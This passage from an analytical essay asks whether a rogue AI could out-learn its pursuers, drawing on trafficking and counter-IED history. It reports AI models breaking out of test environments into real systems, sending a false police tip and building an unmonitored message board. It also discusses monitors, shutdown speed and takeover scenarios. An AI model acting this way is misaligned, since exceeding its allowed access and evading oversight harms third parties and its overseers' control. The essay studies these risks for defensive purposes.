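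Formal training also spreads lessons beyond the people who first learned them. Smith describes how soldiers who taught units in Iraq about explosives sent their material home, where it became part of the training for the next units to deploy. By mid-2006 the Army also had several new companies that specialized in clearing bombs from roads, and their recruits could learn the work without knowing anyone who had been in Iraq in 2003.

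However, an agency can store knowledge and still fail to use it. In the late 1990s the US Army started a project to buy just ten sets of mine-clearing vehicles, and by 2003 its plans for future equipment included nothing similar. British forces had been jamming radio-controlled bombs in Northern Ireland for almost 20 years. The Army therefore had to relearn things that it or its allies already knew. When bombs multiplied in Afghanistan, it was again short of mine-resistant trucks, and many of those it had sent to Iraq were too heavy for Afghan terrain. JIEDDO's plan for 2012 to 2016 aimed to preserve what the military had learned over the previous decade. Shell reports that the organization survived under a new name, with the more modest goal of preparing for surprises.

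An army fighting abroad has limited time to learn. Smith points out that a democracy may pull out of a war it chose to fight if casualties mount or the war drags on, even when it has not lost a battle. Police agencies have more time because they can't withdraw from their own country.

### Counting fentanyl

American drug enforcement still has some of the problems that auditors found at JIEDDO. In September 2025 GAO reported that agencies of the Department of Homeland Security had helped seize almost 460,000 pounds of fentanyl and chemicals used to make it, but that the department had not set up a legally required program to measure the effect of its work.

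The department was ignoring an existing rule, so rules did not cause this failure. Filter's *DHS Doesn’t Collect Mandatory Data on Efficacy of Fentanyl Seizures* reports that the border agency told the auditors the program should not be its responsibility, while the department's leaders treated it as the border agency's problem. The department accepted GAO's recommendations. According to Filter's *DHS Still Doesn’t Know What Its Fentanyl Seizures Actually Do*, it expected to have the program running by the end of July 2026 and its own performance goals ready by the end of October.

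NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported in August on a review by the department's inspector general. The department's investigative branch opened 24 percent fewer fentanyl cases in fiscal year 2025 than the year before, after the department moved agents to immigration work. One drug team shrank from seven agents to two or three. The traffickers it was pursuing benefited as much as if four or five of the team's members had been arrested, although the agents were still employed and could return.

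Fentanyl seizures by the same branch fell by 39 percent that year. Traffickers may have moved less of the drug or found better ways to hide it, or fewer agents may have been looking. The department can't tell how much each of these contributed without the kind of measures that the law already required it to develop.

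## Would faster learning decide a contest with a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is one that acts outside the control of its developers and users. Nobody has yet had to pursue one for months, as the Colombian police pursued the Cali organization. In the incidents that AI companies reported in 2026, models did things they should not have done during tests or internal use, and the companies could still shut them down. Predictions about a longer contest therefore have to rest partly on analogy, and traffickers and terrorists are an obvious comparison.

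The analogy has one large gap, which is that an AI model can be copied, unlike a smuggling ring's best captain. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run many copies of it at once.

### Hundreds of millions of workers

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined the AI company Anthropic, built an argument on this difference in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times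 the size of the US armed forces, including reservists, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky concludes that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, setting aside whether they would want to. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave a roughly 50% chance that things go well even if people remain reckless.

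Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC when he left Google in 2023 that copies of an AI model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. If he is right, the copies would have the fast, open communication that supporters of flat networks attribute to criminals.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist, accepts that a takeover is plausible but doubts that the number of AI copies matters much. It questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, and whether they would be useful outside certain sectors. Rogue copies would have to manage themselves, which might be easier or harder.

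### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, because companies and governments are slow to change how they work. They wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. In it, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

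A rogue AI would not have to reorganize its departments, as a company does, before it got much out of a new technology. If institutions are slow to adapt, the police and regulators pursuing it will be slow too. But a rogue AI that wanted to affect the physical world would need factories, money or people, and would then have to move at something closer to their speed.

Kapoor and his co-authors call for stronger institutions and think that making society more resilient is the most neglected defense. Better backups and safer software, for example, would limit the damage even if the defenders never learned as fast as the AI.

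### What a copy remembers

Illicit groups lose skills when the police arrest the people who have them. An AI would lose much less this way. If the defenders shut down 99 of 100 copies, the last one would still have everything stored in the weights, and it could start new copies without the training period that did so much damage in the imaginary ring with ten skilled posts.

The weights, however, hold only what the model learned in training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. A model can learn from text it reads during a session, such as instructions, error messages and earlier notes, but it forgets this when the session ends unless someone, or the model itself, has saved it where a later copy can read it. Changing the weights takes further training, which usually needs much more computing power and a way to tell good results from bad ones.

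Memory within a session is also imperfect. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training them to remember helped, but OpenAI did that training with its own computers and staff.

If 20 smuggling cells never share information, the police can use a new detection method once against each cell before it learns from its own arrests. Twenty AI copies that share good notes might all change their behavior after the first one is caught. But if the copies keep no notes, the defenders can use the method against all 20 and every replacement, because each replacement starts with the same weights and no memory of the failure.

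AI models can pass on a lesson through text. In a recent contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, an OpenAI model found an improvement, and its entry appeared on the contest's public page. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other competitors had already seen it. Six successive record entries credited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The lesson passed between models from different companies without any change to their weights. It was techne, written clearly enough for anyone to use, and human competitors learned it too.

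The weights could also help the pursuers. If a company's model went rogue, the company would still have the original and could test it thousands of times to see how it reacted. These tests would be imperfect, since a model may behave differently in a test. They would also become less useful if the rogue AI found enough computing power to retrain itself, because the two copies would then become less alike.

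### Sharing and trust

Copies of one model have less reason to distrust each other than members of a smuggling ring do, because the copies share the same training and tendencies. A copy can also send another a long file of notes in less time than a smuggler needs to make a phone call.

AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer, sometimes set up ways to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents built their own message board, which researchers later found. A shared board would help a group of copies learn, but pursuers who found it could read everything the copies had posted, as the Colombian police read the Cali organization's files.

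Groups also need more than communication to work well together. The German anarchists discussed their smuggling problem at length, but nobody had the authority to settle it. Copies of a rogue AI might agree on a coordinator more easily, since they have no rival leaders to offend, but the defenders could then concentrate on finding that coordinator.

### Fifty copies with one opinion

Identical copies of an AI are more likely than people to make the same mistakes. Each of the 50 people in March's simulation starts with a one in three chance of being right about any question, so at least one of them is almost certainly right. If 50 identical copies always gave the same answer, the chance that any of them was right would be only one in three, the same as for a single person.

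Real copies would vary a little more. They may try different things on the same problem, because models usually generate text with some randomness, and they can start with different instructions. But they would still share any biases and gaps in knowledge that came from training. Sharing notes instantly would make them more alike, and in March's simulation an organization whose members agree too soon stops learning.

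Shared flaws matter even more when the defenders have to catch every copy. Suppose a new detection method has a 30 percent chance of working against any particular group. Against 20 human cells with different habits, it catches six on average but has practically no chance of catching all 20. The average is the same against 20 copies with the same habits, but the method catches all of them 30 percent of the time and none otherwise.

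A single surviving copy could restart the others, so catching six of the 20 would achieve little. The defenders would need a method that worked on every copy, which is possible because the copies are alike. If they tried five independent methods, each with a 30 percent chance of working on all the copies, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. This assumes that the copies don't learn between attempts.

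There is some evidence that flaws recur across a family of models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several incidents partly to failings in the company's own security and partly to two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in reports on earlier models.

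### Practice

Militants need practice, which can expose them, but an AI can do some of its practice out of sight. Game-playing programs have become better than any human by playing millions of games against themselves, and a model can try out a piece of software many times on its own computer.

Learning by trial and error works when the computer can tell immediately whether an attempt succeeded. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with results that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Traffickers learned better than militants partly because their results were easier to verify. A rogue AI could probably improve quickly at writing code, but it could learn much less in private about how a bank's fraud department or a foreign government would react to it. That requires metis, the practical knowledge that comes from experience,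 and to gain it the AI would have to deal with real people who might report it.

Test conditions also differ from real ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that its model evaluations will never perfectly match actual use. An AI rehearsing on its own would have the same difficulty. In four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. The models were skilled enough to get into the systems but still acted on a false belief about where they were. Because that belief came from their instructions, the incidents are a reason to doubt that the models understand their surroundings well, but not proof that they can't.

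### Computing power

Smugglers depend on suppliers for cocaine, engines and fiberglass, but they can build a boat in the jungle. A rogue AI could not make its own advanced chips, at least at first, so it would have to use someone else's machines.

Karnofsky's large numbers depend on the AIs having the developer's computers. If those computers can run 300 million copies, a thousandth of the computers can run 300,000, and a millionth can run 300. Three hundred copies of a skilled worker could do a great deal of harm, but they would be closer in size to one of the old Colombian cartels than to an army. Karnofsky thinks people could make life harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to be safe from shutdown.

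Computing power limits how fast a rogue AI can learn as well as how many copies it can run. Copies can share notes using little computing power, but retraining the weights takes a lot, and a rogue AI might have to stop some copies from working to free up machines for it. It would have to choose between using the skills it had and acquiring new ones (March's trade-off between exploitation and exploration), while a developer with far more chips could do both.

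How much the defenders gain from this depends on whether they can find the machines. A company knows which chips in its own data centers are running its model, but it may not know what a customer on another continent is doing with rented ones. Police had the same problem with semi-submersibles, which they could stop fairly easily once they found them.

### From 72 days to 35 seconds

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. It was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and it wrote as if it were a possible witness. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

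OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a very different figure. Control Room, a central system that tracks the models running across OpenAI's research computers, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails. Separate monitoring systems have to notice the problem first.

The figures cover different parts of a response:

| From | To | Time | What it leaves out |
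|---|---|---|---|
| The false police tip | Anthropic's discovery of it | 72 days | Any attempt by the model to hide |
| Discovery of the tip | Telling the police | 9 days | Fixing the cause |
| A break-in during a test in January 2026 | Anthropic's discovery of it in August | About 7 months | Any attempt to stop it |
| A decision to stop a job at OpenAI | The end of the model's output | 35 seconds | Noticing the problem and deciding what to do |

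A company took 72 days to notice something it was not looking for. The model was doing a task people had given it, and its instructions ruled out several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but did not mention submitting forms. The harm was small because the police website had marked the tip as spam and no detective saw it. A company might respond much faster to something serious, although one took about seven months to find a break-in.

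The 35 seconds cover only the last step of the response, and only on OpenAI's research computers. Control Room can't stop a copy running on someone else's machines. Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes to come and a manager needs another 20 to decide. Cutting the last step from 35 seconds to five would then save only about 1 percent of a response that takes just under 51 minutes. If nobody notices the problem for 72 days, the speed of the last step hardly matters.

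Neither figure measures learning. Stopping a job, like seizing one boat, counts as learning only if the defenders then change their methods. The best evidence comes from the weeks after July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests in response and nine days later reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. By August 31 it had announced changes to its containment and monitoring.

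The companies responded in about six weeks, much faster than the Pentagon's six years against roadside bombs. Their job was easier, since they could change their own software without new laws or factories. They also learned from each other's failures in public, which smugglers can't do safely. But six weeks could still be a long time against a model that worked day and night.

### Defenders with AI

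Defenders have AI too, so both sides can benefit from running many fast copies. After finding the incident from January, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per record, a person would need about 380 working years to do the same review.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. If Claude missed one serious incident in five, it would still find all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic's earlier, smaller search also relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed the set that contained the January incident.

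If the monitor and the suspect are versions of the same model, they may also share blind spots, so the monitor could overlook the kind of mistake that the suspect tends to make. A company can reduce this risk by adding a monitor from another developer, or by having people check a random sample, which costs more. Monitoring is already expensive, adding about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

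AI does little to speed up decisions that people have to make. Anthropic took nine days after discovering the false tip to tell the police, and reviewing records faster would not have shortened that delay. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect institutions to set the pace here. A company can shorten such delays by deciding in advance what a monitor may do on its own. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Giving monitors more authority would save time, but false alarms would interrupt more work.

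### How long a faster learner needs

A faster learner starting from behind needs time to catch up, and it can lose before then. Suppose a rogue AI has 1 unit of capability and the defenders have 99. In the contest model that Trebbi and colleagues used for bombs in Afghanistan, it would win one contest in 100. If its capability doubles every month and the defenders' stays the same, it catches up after about 6.6 months. If the defenders' capability doubles every two months, catching up takes about 13 months.

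Now suppose the defenders have a 30 percent chance each month of finding and stopping every copy. The AI's chance of lasting until the sides are level is about 9 percent if the defenders don't improve (0.7⁶·⁶) and about 1 percent if they do. If the monthly chance is only 5 percent, those figures rise to 71 and 51 percent. In this example, the AI's prospects depend at least as much on how well the defenders can find it as on how fast it learns.

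These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The starting point may matter most. Karnofsky imagines AIs that already do much of the world's work and number in the hundreds of millions or more before they turn against people. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions can break out quickly once people see a chance of winning. Such AIs would start nearly level with the defenders or ahead of them, so they would have little need to learn faster.
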